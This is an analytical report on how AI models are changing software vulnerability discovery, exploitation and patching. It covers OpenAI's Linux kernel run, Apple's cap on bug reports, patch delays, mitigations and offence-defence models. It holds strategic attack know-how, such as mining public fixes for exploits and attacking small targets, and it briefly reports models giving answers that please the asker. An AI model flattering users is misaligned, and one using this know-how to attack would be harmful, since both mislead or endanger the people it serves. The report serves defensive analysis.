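Google's November report counted 22 exploited zero-days in August alone, nearly a quarter of the total for all of 2025. At that pace, attackers would exploit 264 in a year, far above the recent annual range of 60 to 100 that Charrier and colleagues describe. But one month is too little to establish a trend, and a single exploit chain can add several flaws to the count. For example, the two PaperCut flaws that attackers used together may account for two of the 22.

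Other companies have not found the same increase. Rapid7 found that high-severity disclosures doubled in a year, from 4,268 to 8,539, while the number of vulnerabilities confirmed as exploited fell slightly to 40, according to Cyber Daily. VulnCheck's count of flaws attacked within a month of publication was almost flat in the first half of 2026. Google's data runs to the end of August, so Google and VulnCheck could both be right if attacks picked up over the summer. The companies also have different customers and define exploitation differently.

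It is also unclear whether attackers prefer the flaws AI finds. Google found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code from another machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is mostly because researchers tend to point their agents at sensitive code. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found AI-discovered flaws no more or less likely to be exploited than others, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. But evidence of attacks often appears long after disclosure, and programmes such as Project Glasswing ran for only part of that period, as The Next Web points out.

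Attackers may exploit a flaw that AI found without using AI themselves. In February, BeyondTrust disclosed a serious flaw in its remote-access software that an AI agent from the company Hacktron had found. Google saw one group exploit it within four days and five more within seven, but these groups are not known to have used AI.

### When deception matters more than an exploit

The price of an exploit matters little in a large theft that depends mainly on deception. Suppose a group plans to steal $3 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange and spends six months winning its employees' trust. The illustrative $22,000 for an expert's work would be less than a thousandth of one percent of the expected proceeds. Such a group can already afford several exploits, and AI would save it more by shortening the months spent winning trust. Cheaper exploits matter more to a small criminal group that expects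 to make $50,000 from an attack.

Cheaper exploits therefore don't lead directly to more or larger thefts. An up-to-date operating system also offers limited protection when an employee trusts the wrong person or a company's own software has too much access.

### Why AI's part is hard to establish

The public record probably misses many uses of AI. An exploit doesn't normally show how its author developed it, and an attacker can easily remove the kind of comments that revealed the use of AI in the May exploit. Investigators often recover only traces of an attack, not the exploit itself. Attackers who run open-weight models themselves also leave no logs with an AI company.

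Several of the known cases were discovered because the attackers were careless. The operators of exploit_agent and the ransomware affiliates both left their servers exposed. More careful groups may be doing the same things unnoticed. Riley also reports that fully automated attacks currently leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect than attacks in which a person uses AI quietly.

There is no comprehensive record of how attackers made their exploits, and official vulnerability records don't help much. Markovic notes that CVE entries have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and that cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

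The record can also overstate AI's importance. A criminal who builds an exploit by hand and asks a model to tidy the code may leave the same traces as one who relied on the model throughout. Others can copy a published exploit that a researcher built with AI, without needing AI themselves.

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products or services. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), which announced Google's November findings, also promotes Google's AI defence product. Google has a commercial reason to call the threat new and serious, but it has unusually good access because it investigates break-ins and can see how hackers use Gemini. VulnCheck and Rapid7 also sell security services, yet their figures are less alarming, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain what a company reports.

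A change in who uses zero-days might be better evidence of AI's role in exploit development than the style of an exploit's code. Charrier and colleagues attributed nine zero-days to financially motivated groups in 2025, five in 2024 and ten in 2023. If AI is making new exploits affordable to ordinary criminals, the yearly number should rise well above ten, even if investigators can't tell how they built any particular exploit.

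## How fast defenders find, fix and install

A fix protects a machine only once someone installs it. Google's counts suggest that attackers exploited about twice as many already-fixed flaws per month in 2026 as in 2025. AI has mostly sped up the first step of repair, which is finding the flaws. Antipov (2026) reports in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* that OpenAI's agents took 12 hours in October to find 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel. By the end of the ten-day project, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws that gave root access.

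### From report to protected machine

| Stage | What AI speeds up | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports | Reproducing the flaw, spotting duplicates | Deciding whether it matters and how urgently |
| Writing a fix | Drafting the change | Reviewing and approving it |
| Testing | Rerunning the exploit, writing test programs | Judging whether the change is safe for other software and hardware |
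| Release | Comparatively little | Deciding when to ship and what to tell the public |
| Installation | Working out which machines need the update | Agreeing on a time to restart them, replacing those that can't run it |

Suppose a vendor takes 10 days to assess a report, 4 to write the fix, 20 to test it and 16 to release it, and a customer takes another 30 to install it. The flaw stays open for 80 days. Using an AI model to write the fix in an hour would save about 4 days, while installing the update within 2 days would save 28.

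Speeding up one stage can also lengthen the queue at the next. If a team can check 50 reports a week and AI increases the number coming in to 80, the backlog grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks, a new report waits six weeks before anyone reads it, no matter how quickly the team could write the fix.

Finding flaws has become cheap. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, describes one anonymous search in his slides *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026). The search covered 200 targets in three days for $10,000 and produced 108 verified critical findings, at about $93 each, all of which then needed fixes.

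### Apple's limit on bug reports

In June 2026, Apple limited how many vulnerability reports a researcher may have open at once. Researchers who reach the limit must wait 30 days or ask for a higher one, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Ticong (2026) notes in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* that the size of the limit is secret.

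The limit became widely known in August, when the security firm Bynario complained about it to the Financial Times. Bynario's seven employees had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. They had sent Apple five reports that year before they hit the limit, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). The findings they then couldn't submit included an exploit that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Bynario's chief executive put the exploit's price on the criminal market at $100,000 to $200,000, Bitdefender reports.

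Apple says it set the limit because amateurs were using AI to send in large numbers of poor reports, some about bugs that didn't exist, and real reports were getting lost among them. It told the Financial Times that researchers "can easily request an increase to that limit at any time". It is unclear whether Bynario had asked for an increase. Apple contacted the firm because of the newspaper's inquiries and has since received the details of the exploit.

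The delay probably lasted weeks, since the limit was at most about two months old when the story appeared. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) identifies one of the blocked exploits as Bynario's Screen Sharing bug, CVE-2026-43760. If that is correct, the report reached Apple fairly soon, because Apple fixed the bug on 27 July, a week before the article. But the exploit that Apple was still reviewing in August more likely used a different bug.

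Apple's limit is understandable given how much work bad reports cause. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed more than 15% of the reports to their reward programme before the surge in AI-generated reports, and less than 5% in 2025. If each report takes an hour to check, finding one real flaw now takes more than 20 hours, up from under 7. But a limit per researcher is crude, because it restricts a firm that has found 50 real bugs as much as an amateur whose 50 reports are all wrong. A researcher without a newspaper's attention might also have waited longer than Bynario did.

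Rewards probably make the problem worse. Apple pays up to $2 million for the most serious exploit chains, and more with bonuses, so a report that costs almost nothing to generate can be worth sending even if it is almost certainly wrong. curl stopped paying rewards in early 2026. The Linux kernel's security team doesn't pay for reports, so it has never had this problem with rewards. AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026) suggests this as one reason the AI-written reports the team receives are better. Kroah-Hartman said in March that those reports had recently gone from junk to real bugs (Vaughan-Nichols, *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*, 2026).

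Better reports still take time to handle. The kernel team now asks reporters to include a first attempt at a fix and to copy in the developers responsible for the affected code. It has also started writing down which kinds of attack it considers a security problem, which should reduce arguments over reports that fall outside the definition. The kernel runs most of the world's servers, but Kroah-Hartman's slides mention funding for only one full-time developer to help the team.

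Apple asks for a working exploit and discourages lengthy AI-written descriptions. This is a sensible filter, since an imaginary bug can't have a working exploit, but it is harder on independent researchers because they have less access to models that can build exploits.

### What became of OpenAI's Linux fixes

OpenAI's agents drafted a fix for each of the 948 flaws, but the developers in charge of each part of the kernel have to review the fixes and decide whether to accept them, as Fikar points out in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*. Some news reports treated the drafted fixes as final. Fadilpašić (2026) uses "patched" in the headline *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, and Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes the flaws as found and fixed.

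OpenAI had sent them hundreds of reports and proposed fixes by early November, starting with the most serious. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the position at the end of the ten-day project:

| Status | Flaws | Share of 948 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the main version of the kernel | 61 | 6% |
| Fix in preparation | 43 | 5% |
| Under public discussion | 299 | 32% |
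| None of these | 545 | 57% |

The last row assumes that the other three don't overlap. The numbers also include flaws that Linux developers had found and dealt with independently, so they don't measure how many of OpenAI's own fixes the developers accepted.

Sixty-one fixes in ten days is fast compared with the 93 days Apple took to fix Calif's two bugs, although Apple's figure includes the time until users could install the fix. At 61 fixes every ten days, the kernel would have all 948 after about five months. Review alone could take that long. At two hours each, the reviews would take almost 1,900 hours, or close to a year of one person's work. Many people share this work, but a fix to an obscure network protocol may have to wait for the one person who understands it.

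The kernel's developers already handle large numbers of flaws. Each release now fixes nearly 2,000 with CVE numbers, up from about 500 for several years before, according to TechSpot (2026). OpenAI's 948 would add about half a release's worth. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) notes that most of the 2,000 are minor and in old drivers. But each of OpenAI's flaws can give root access, so they deserve more careful review.

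There is little evidence yet about the quality of OpenAI's fixes. Its researchers had good reason to check everything before sending it, because in an earlier run, 20 of 200 successful exploits had gained root through a different flaw from the one the agent was meant to test. If nobody had noticed, developers might have hurried to fix 20 flaws that were perhaps harmless and left the ones that gave root unfixed. OpenAI then tightened its checks.

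Tests of other AI-written fixes give a rough idea of how many of OpenAI's drafts may be wrong. Early in 2026, Kroah-Hartman used what he called "a really stupid prompt" to generate 60 fixes for the kernel. About a third were wrong, though even these pointed to a fairly real problem. He wrote in later slides that the best models are still wrong a quarter of the time, but he did not separate reports from fixes. At that rate, 237 of OpenAI's 948 drafts would be wrong. Better models and OpenAI's own review should lower that number, but the developers still have to read every draft to find the bad ones.

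A bad fix can do more harm than a bad report. It might hide the crash without removing the flaw, break something that worked, or create a new vulnerability. Kim believes a fix for Dirty Frag introduced another vulnerability, Fragnesia. Kroah-Hartman also complains of smaller problems. The models tend to give answers that please the person asking, and they add long descriptions and too many comments, all of which a reviewer has to read.

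Other comments from the kernel's developers are more positive. In November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into it, thought the flood of AI bug reports might be settling down. In the part of the kernel that runs small programs for tasks such as filtering network traffic, AI had contributed more fixes than reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. If this becomes common, developers will spend less time writing fixes and more time checking them. Torvalds also called AI a useful tool that can still burden the people who maintain the code, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Team Publishes 432 CVEs In Two Days*.

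OpenAI is paying for some of the checking elsewhere. In its programme for open-source software, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and often write the fix in the style a project prefers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges that AI models produce many false positives, which would add to the developers' backlog without this checking. OpenAI plans to handle the rest of the Linux flaws through the same programme. The pace will then depend on paid engineers instead of volunteers, and paid engineers are easier to hire.

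Even if developers fix all 948 flaws, the kernel will still contain others like them. GPT-5.6 Sol's run in July cost about $3,100 per root exploit. Developers then spent three months fixing and improving the kernel, yet the stronger model still found far more flaws in October. That run covered only about 7% of the kernel's code, although the agents had selected those parts as most worth checking.

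### Fixes that attackers can read first

Linux developers discuss most changes on public mailing lists, where anyone can read the proposed code. Public review catches mistakes, but it also gives attackers the same hints as a finished update, before any user has the fix. The 299 flaws under public discussion are exposed in this way, as were the flaws behind the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied.

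A Linux fix goes through more steps before it reaches users. It first enters the main version of the kernel. Other developers adapt it to the older versions that most people run, and companies such as Red Hat then test it and ship it in their own distributions. Suppose a fix becomes public on day 0, enters the main kernel on day 10 and reaches a distribution on day 25, and a server's owner installs it on day 30. An attacker who can turn the fix into an exploit in one day has 29 days to use it, and the owner is responsible for only the last five.

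Attackers have to recognise which changes fix a vulnerability, since developers often don't label them. This used to provide some protection because few people had the time to read thousands of changes. A model can read them all, and each fix it identifies shows how the developers corrected the flaw. In Anthropic's Firefox and Windows tests, Mythos Preview still produced no exploit for more than half of the fixes, so attackers would not necessarily be able to exploit all 299 publicly discussed flaws.

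Developers could discuss more fixes in private until users have them, but then fewer people would look for mistakes, and keeping hundreds of flaws secret among dozens of companies is hard. Getting fixes from the main kernel to the distributions faster would help more. Pasting an unreleased fix into an online chatbot shares it with another company. Kroah-Hartman advises people to run models on their own computers and never to upload information that isn't public.

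### Why machines stay unpatched

Organisations often take weeks to install a fix after it is released. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and that about 8% were still unfixed after a year. These figures cover all kinds of software, from operating systems to network equipment, and predate the models discussed here. They also concern flaws that attackers were known to be using, which organisations had more reason to fix than most.

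A personal laptop that updates itself overnight usually installs fixes much sooner. A Mac that nobody uses in person may not, and the victims of the Screen Sharing attacks may have gone up to 16 days without Apple's July update.

Servers fall behind on kernel updates because installing one normally requires a restart. A shop would lose sales if it restarted its payment server at noon, so it first tests the update on a spare machine and then waits for a quiet night to install it. Some Linux distributions can patch a running kernel without a restart, but this doesn't work for every fix.

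The more fixes there are, the harder it is to choose which ones are worth an interruption. The kernel team once published 432 CVE entries in two days, and administrators had to work out which of them affected their systems. Many concerned old drivers, so a company whose servers don't use those drivers could ignore those entries. AI could help by comparing each entry with a list of what the company runs, but a wrong answer would leave a dangerous flaw open, as Claude's mistake about the macOS file-sharing bug could have.

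Owners can also rank updates by who uses the machine. Kroah-Hartman considered the spring's Linux root flaws "very minor" because few systems now have users their owners don't trust, according to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. His point is fair for a server with one administrator, but it applies less to a university computer with 500 student accounts, or to a web server where an attacker has already taken over the website and needs root to go further.

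Old machines may never receive a fix. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, although owners could sign up for extra updates. Many of the PCs still running it don't meet the requirements of Windows 11. A router or camera that runs Linux depends on its manufacturer to adapt each kernel fix, and the manufacturer may have stopped doing so or gone out of business. In that case, any flaws that AI finds in the device's kernel will remain there even after Linux's developers fix them.

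The last stages can be much faster for browsers than for operating systems. Google fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in two successive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, and has since sped up its releases. It can do this because Chrome downloads its own updates and needs only a browser restart to install them. An operating system has to support far more hardware and keep other companies' programs running.

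### Outages from hurried patching

Installing updates faster risks causing outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. It was one of several outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 that the Associated Press covered in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Others hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

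That explanation applies only to the NSA. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The failures may have happened in the same week by coincidence. Still, the NSA has more security expertise than almost any other organisation, so its outage suggests that smaller organisations will also have trouble if they try to patch as quickly.

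An owner has to weigh the risk that an update causes an outage against the risk of a break-in before it is installed. Suppose installing an update at once has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, and a week of testing reduces this to 0.5%. Testing then saves $7,500 on average. If a break-in would cost $5 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of one during that week is below 0.15%. Two years ago, the chance may have been that low for most new flaws. It is probably higher now for a flaw that attackers can exploit over the internet, with an exploit they can build in a day.

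Installing an update in steps lets a company start quickly and limits the damage if the update is faulty. A company might update 1% of its machines in the first hour, 10% by the evening and the rest the next day if nothing breaks. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. If it had started with 1%, it would have crashed about 85,000 and could have stopped there. Steps work less well for a single critical server, which has to be updated all at once.

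### Defences that don't depend on each fix

Some defences work against undiscovered flaws, so they don't depend on how fast anyone patches. Some of these defences hold up much better than others against exploits built with AI.

Mitigations have the best test results, but these are mixed. Standard defences stopped most of the exploits in ExploitGym, where each agent had to use one assigned flaw. But all 948 of OpenAI's Linux exploits worked with the usual protections switched on. According to Leong, those protections included random kernel addresses and a processor feature that stops the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory. The agents could choose among 1,724 reproduced flaws, so they could succeed even if the protections blocked some of them. Mitigations therefore protect better against an attacker limited to one flaw than against one who can search the whole kernel.

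Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is stronger, but Calif got past it. TechSpot notes that it also doesn't apply to attacks that don't corrupt memory, such as Bynario's Screen Sharing exploit.

Memory-safe languages prevent most memory corruption. In principle, writing the kernel in one would have blocked about 90% of the public exploits in *What Do They Fix?*. But the kernel has tens of millions of lines of C, and rewriting them would take many years and introduce new logic errors. If memory corruption became rare, attackers would probably turn to logic errors like Copy Fail, which AI models are already good at finding.

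Switching off unused services takes less work and can protect a computer the same day. Calif's Screen Sharing exploits couldn't work on Macs where the feature was off. Switching a service off protects against every flaw in it, including ones that only an attacker knows about. An owner who needs the service can still block it from the public internet, which would have kept out anyone scanning for open Macs. The difficulty is knowing which services are running. A company with 3,000 computers may not remember that someone turned on Screen Sharing on six of them in 2023.

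The same idea works inside the kernel. Kroah-Hartman recommends not letting untrusted users administer the network, because that permission lets them reach a lot of kernel code they otherwise couldn't. OpenAI's agents looked for flaws in code that an ordinary user can reach, so limiting that access should leave an attacker fewer flaws to choose from. It is not known how many of the 948 exploits would have failed on a machine with stricter settings, but OpenAI could find out by rerunning them on one.

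Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a successful exploit. Antipov reports that OpenAI called for stronger isolation as well as faster fixes after its Linux run. How much isolation helps depends on where the boundary is. Cloud companies often run several customers' programs in separate containers that share one kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel can usually reach all of them. Virtual machines each have their own kernel, so an attacker with root access in one needs a second exploit to reach the others.

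AI agents can build such chains too, and Anthropic's models have done so, but to cross a second boundary the attacker must still find a flaw in a different and usually much smaller piece of software. None of the 948 Linux exploits is known to break out of a virtual machine. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's agents couldn't have found one that does, because they were looking for ways to gain root access.

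Isolation may be the only alternative to replacing a machine that will never get another update. For example, a hospital can put a ten-year-old scanner on a separate network where it can only exchange images with one server. The scanner's kernel stays as vulnerable as before, but an attacker who steals a receptionist's password can no longer reach the scanner directly.

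## Whether the balance shifts towards attackers

AI has made exploits cheaper to build, but it has also made flaws cheaper to find and fix, so a low price per exploit doesn't by itself mean that attackers are gaining. Who gains depends mostly on whether fixes reach the machine. Attackers probably gain for a while against a laptop that updates itself and then lose ground, but if a device will never get another update, they gain for as long as it stays in use.

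### What the balance measures

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) expresses the offence-defence balance as the defenders' spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. If defenders spend $2 million a year on a system and an attacker needs $20,000 to break in, the ratio is 100.

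If AI cuts the attacker's cost from $20,000 to $2,000 and does nothing for the defenders, who spend $2 million, the ratio of the defenders' spending to the attacker's rises from 100 to 1,000. But if AI also makes the defenders' money go further, the attacker may need $20,000 again, and the ratio returns to 100.

Defenders share the cost of defence: vendors pay to find flaws and write fixes, and every owner pays to test and install them. Garfinkel and Dafoe define the balance between attack and defence for a particular aim and particular opponents, so there is more than one balance. For example, breaking into one minister's laptop has a different balance from mining cryptocurrency on any server that is open to attack.

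Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and finds no single answer to which side AI helps. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) describes the net advantage as "not predetermined" and likely to vary from tool to tool. Checking the premises of the main arguments one at a time is therefore more useful than seeking a general verdict.

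### One way in

Dowd (2021), in *Security Technology Arms Race*, repeats an old saying that defenders must be right all the time, but offence "has to be right just once". Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, cites Ross Anderson's mathematical version of this argument. If a system has 1,000 equally obscure flaws and defenders fix 900, an attacker can still use any of the other 100, and finding one flaw is much less work than finding them all.

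The premise is true of a single program that an attacker can reach directly, but most organisations have several defences between an attacker and anything valuable. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates what happens if AI lets attackers make huge numbers of different attempts. If each of *n* independent defences fails with probability *p*, a single attempt gets past all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ.

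If each defence stops only half of the attempts that reach it, 100 attempts against ten defences have about a 9% chance of producing a break-in. If attempts increase a thousandfold to 100,000, a break-in is practically certain, but doubling the number of defences to twenty brings the chance back down to about 9%.

The calculation depends on the defences being independent, but those on a single computer often aren't. Antivirus software, access rules and activity logs all rely on the kernel, so an attacker with a kernel exploit may be able to switch off all three. Twenty separate defences would also annoy users and cost money, as Lohn acknowledges.

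Attackers who learn from their failures are harder to stop. In another of Lohn's examples, an organisation has 15 defences, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to break and then stays broken. Every attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, who then remove the attacker and repair everything. If 100,000 attackers try, the chance that even one gets through is below 5%. With only seven such defences, about 100 would get through.

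The result also depends on how quickly attackers learn. If an attacker always beat each defence on the second attempt, getting past 15 defences would take only 30 attempts, and about one attacker in five would get through unnoticed. Detection therefore matters more when attacks are cheap and attackers are inventive. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts must avoid detection on every one.

### Exploits that arrive before the update

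Attackers can also now build an exploit from a fix faster than most owners install it, which favours them, but they have little left to gain from more speed. Suppose an owner takes 30 days to install a fix. If an exploit takes 20 days to build, the machine is exposed for 10 days. Cutting the build time to one day adds 19 days of exposure, but cutting it further to an hour adds less than a day. With a one-day build time, the owner could remove 27 of the 29 exposed days by installing the fix in three days.

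Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) concludes that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Many organisations take weeks to install even urgent updates, so that condition often isn't met.

In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, DeSouza (2026), who runs Google's security products, worries less about speed than about the number of exploits organisations will face at once. DeSouza writes that the time between disclosure and attack has already largely vanished, but VulnCheck's median of 80 days suggests this isn't yet true of most flaws attackers use. The point about numbers is still sound, because an owner who can cope with one emergency update a month may not cope with ten.

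Rescorla's paper, which dates from 2004, shows how slow installation can make a fix do more harm than good. Publishing a flaw leads to attacks on people who haven't installed the fix. Keeping quiet causes no attacks unless a criminal finds the same flaw. If the criminal does, there is a period of secret attacks, and the public ones follow when the flaw eventually comes out. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

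*p* × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage

where *p* is the probability that a criminal finds the flaw independently. If secret attacks would cost $2 million and public ones $10 million, publishing pays only when *p* is above 83%. If faster installation cuts the public damage to $1 million, the threshold falls to 33%.

As AI makes it easier to search for flaws, criminals become more likely to find one that defenders already know about, which strengthens the case for publishing a fix. But AI also speeds up exploit building, so publishing a fix can lead to more damage before users install it. Installing fixes faster is the one change that clearly helps defenders.

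### Targets that used to be too small

Cheaper exploits also make less common software worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues describe a criminal who has good models but few skilled helpers and wants the largest total profit from many different victims. Such a criminal can accept a low success rate because a failed attempt costs almost nothing.

ExploitGym's costs support this. With standard defences off, GPT-5.5 failed on 87% of the tasks, at an estimated average of $34.55 per task, according to Wang and colleagues. Even including the failures, each success cost only about $260. However, the agents started with an input that triggered the flaw, and a criminal would first have to find such an input.

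Cheaper exploits could make less widely used products profitable to attack. If a criminal can get into 5% of the machines running a product and make $50 from each, an exploit that costs $22,000 pays for itself only if at least 8,800 machines run the product. At $1,279, about 510 are enough. The lower price comes from OpenAI's Linux run, and an obscure product could be easier to exploit because few people have checked it, or harder because its code is difficult to obtain.

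Zhuo and colleagues also expect attackers to reach better-protected systems through poorly maintained devices, such as a forgotten network camera at a company that keeps its servers up to date. Once inside, an agent could read the victim's documents and decide what would be most damaging to steal or lock, which used to take too much human time to be worth doing for small victims. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also predicts far more attacks as AI replaces skilled people, whose scarcity has limited the number of attacks.

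One objection is that criminals may avoid tools that often fail or attract attention. Zhuo and colleagues reply that phishing kits (ready-made tools for stealing passwords through fake websites) were also unreliable at first, and criminals still made money with them. This is plausible for criminals who attack thousands of small targets, but a spy who must not alert the victim has more reason to avoid unreliable tools.

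Owners of unusual software can also use AI to search it for flaws. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build their own attacking agents. They argue that ordinary scanning finds flaws but predicts poorly which ones attackers will use. They would use the agents' results to train separate models that can only detect and repair flaws and are safe to release.

The paper, written in February 2026, describes agents trained to find zero-days as largely unexplored. By November, OpenAI's agents had found and exploited hundreds of Linux flaws, so defenders with access to the best models already have much of what the paper recommends. That helps little when no one is left to fix a product. An agent can show that a discontinued camera is vulnerable, but the camera's owner may only be able to disconnect it.

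### Searching before release

Defenders can search new software for flaws before anyone uses it, which attackers usually cannot do. Fixing a flaw before release avoids the two weakest parts of ordinary repair, because no one has to install an update and the fix doesn't show attackers how to break into machines still running an older version.

Anthropic bases much of its long-run optimism on this. Carlini and colleagues expect a "fraught" transition first, but also expect AI models to write much of the improved code. DeSouza also expects a dangerous period before code becomes harder to exploit than ever.

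Anthropic's comparison of its models with fuzzers is only partly reassuring. A fuzzer produces crashes, but an attacker still needed an expert to turn one into an exploit, whereas Mythos Preview can do both. Anthropic also sells the models it hopes defenders will use. Carlini and colleagues don't say how long the transition will last, but they acknowledge that security may need rebuilding from the ground up, so they aren't predicting that better scanning alone will be enough.

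Firefox is the most encouraging case so far. Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in version 148 with the help of Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. Two versions later, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all". Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which suggests that a shortage of such researchers had been the main obstacle to finding them.

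Access to source code gives developers only a limited advantage over attackers. Anyone can read the code of Firefox, Linux and FreeBSD, so it gives their developers no head start. Microsoft does have a head start with Windows, whose source is closed, and the agents in KEX-bench struggled without that source. But Mythos Preview turned eight Windows fixes into full exploits by working from the compiled programs. As models get better at this, keeping the source secret will protect Windows less.

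A fix also protects everyone who installs it. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that attackers have had the advantage across the internet for decades, and recommends defences like this, in which one action protects many people. Automatic updates can deliver a fix to a million laptops in a few days, and an exploit for that flaw then stops working on all of them.

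### Whether vulnerabilities run out

The long-run case for defenders is much stronger if the supply of vulnerabilities is limited, because fixing one flaw out of 500 matters far more than fixing one out of an almost endless supply.

Rescorla used a US government database of vulnerabilities to check whether the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. If it was, researchers should have reported fewer flaws over time in any given version of a program. Reports showed no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Even under assumptions that favoured a decline, finding half of the flaws would have taken about two and a half years. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and suggested spending less on finding flaws and more on installing fixes.

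In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter answered with better data on OpenBSD. They traced each vulnerability back to the version that introduced it and counted only those already present in May 1998. Researchers reported 58 of these in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second. The decline was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old vulnerabilities that were eventually reported. It was also slower than *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had predicted from a smaller dataset.

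Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports may fall because few flaws are left, or because researchers have lost interest or have found everything their methods can detect. Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two thirds of the old OpenBSD vulnerabilities had been found by 2005. Yet after two more decades of searching by others, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. New tools may therefore find many flaws even when human researchers are finding few.

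*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both programs became more secure with age. Its Firefox data contain 1,630 vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020, or about 180 a year. The 271 that Mozilla fixed in one release therefore equal about a year and a half of earlier discoveries. The two totals may have been counted differently, but the AI search found many flaws that years of human work had missed.

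Garfinkel and Dafoe explain how more searching can first help attackers and then defenders. In their simplest model, both sides find flaws at random from a fixed supply, and the attacker can use only those the defenders have missed. If there are *N* flaws and each side finds *x* of them, the attacker expects to have *x* × (*N* − *x*)/*N* usable flaws. With 100 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws only the attacker has |
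|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both sides mostly adds to the flaws attackers can use. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further searching by both removes more usable flaws than it adds. This turning point shifts if one side searches harder than the other.

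Linux still seems well short of that point, since OpenAI's October run found far more flaws there than its July run, despite three months of repairs. This also conflicts with the model's assumption that the supply of findable flaws is fixed. Each better AI model makes more flaws findable, so defenders have to search the same code again. They benefit if they get the better model first, so the months before an open-weight model catches up matter.

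### Code written by AI

New code adds new vulnerabilities. Shi and colleagues found that programs improve as developers repair old code, but that newer code isn't necessarily more secure when it is first written. Their data end in 2020, before AI wrote much software, so the data can't show whether AI makes more or fewer mistakes than people.

Even if AI makes code safer, the total number of vulnerabilities can rise if projects add much more code. Ozment and Schechter counted about 6.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines in OpenBSD. At that rate, a project that adds a million lines a year adds about seven vulnerabilities a year. If AI lets it add four million lines a year with half as many vulnerabilities per million, it adds about 13.

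If AI also helps the developers remove 30 flaws a year, the project still removes more than it adds. But the figure of 6.6 includes only the flaws that people found and reported. If the true rate is ten times as high, the project adds 132 a year and removes 30. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth from the number of flaws that AI finds, because the flaws found in a record year may be old or new.

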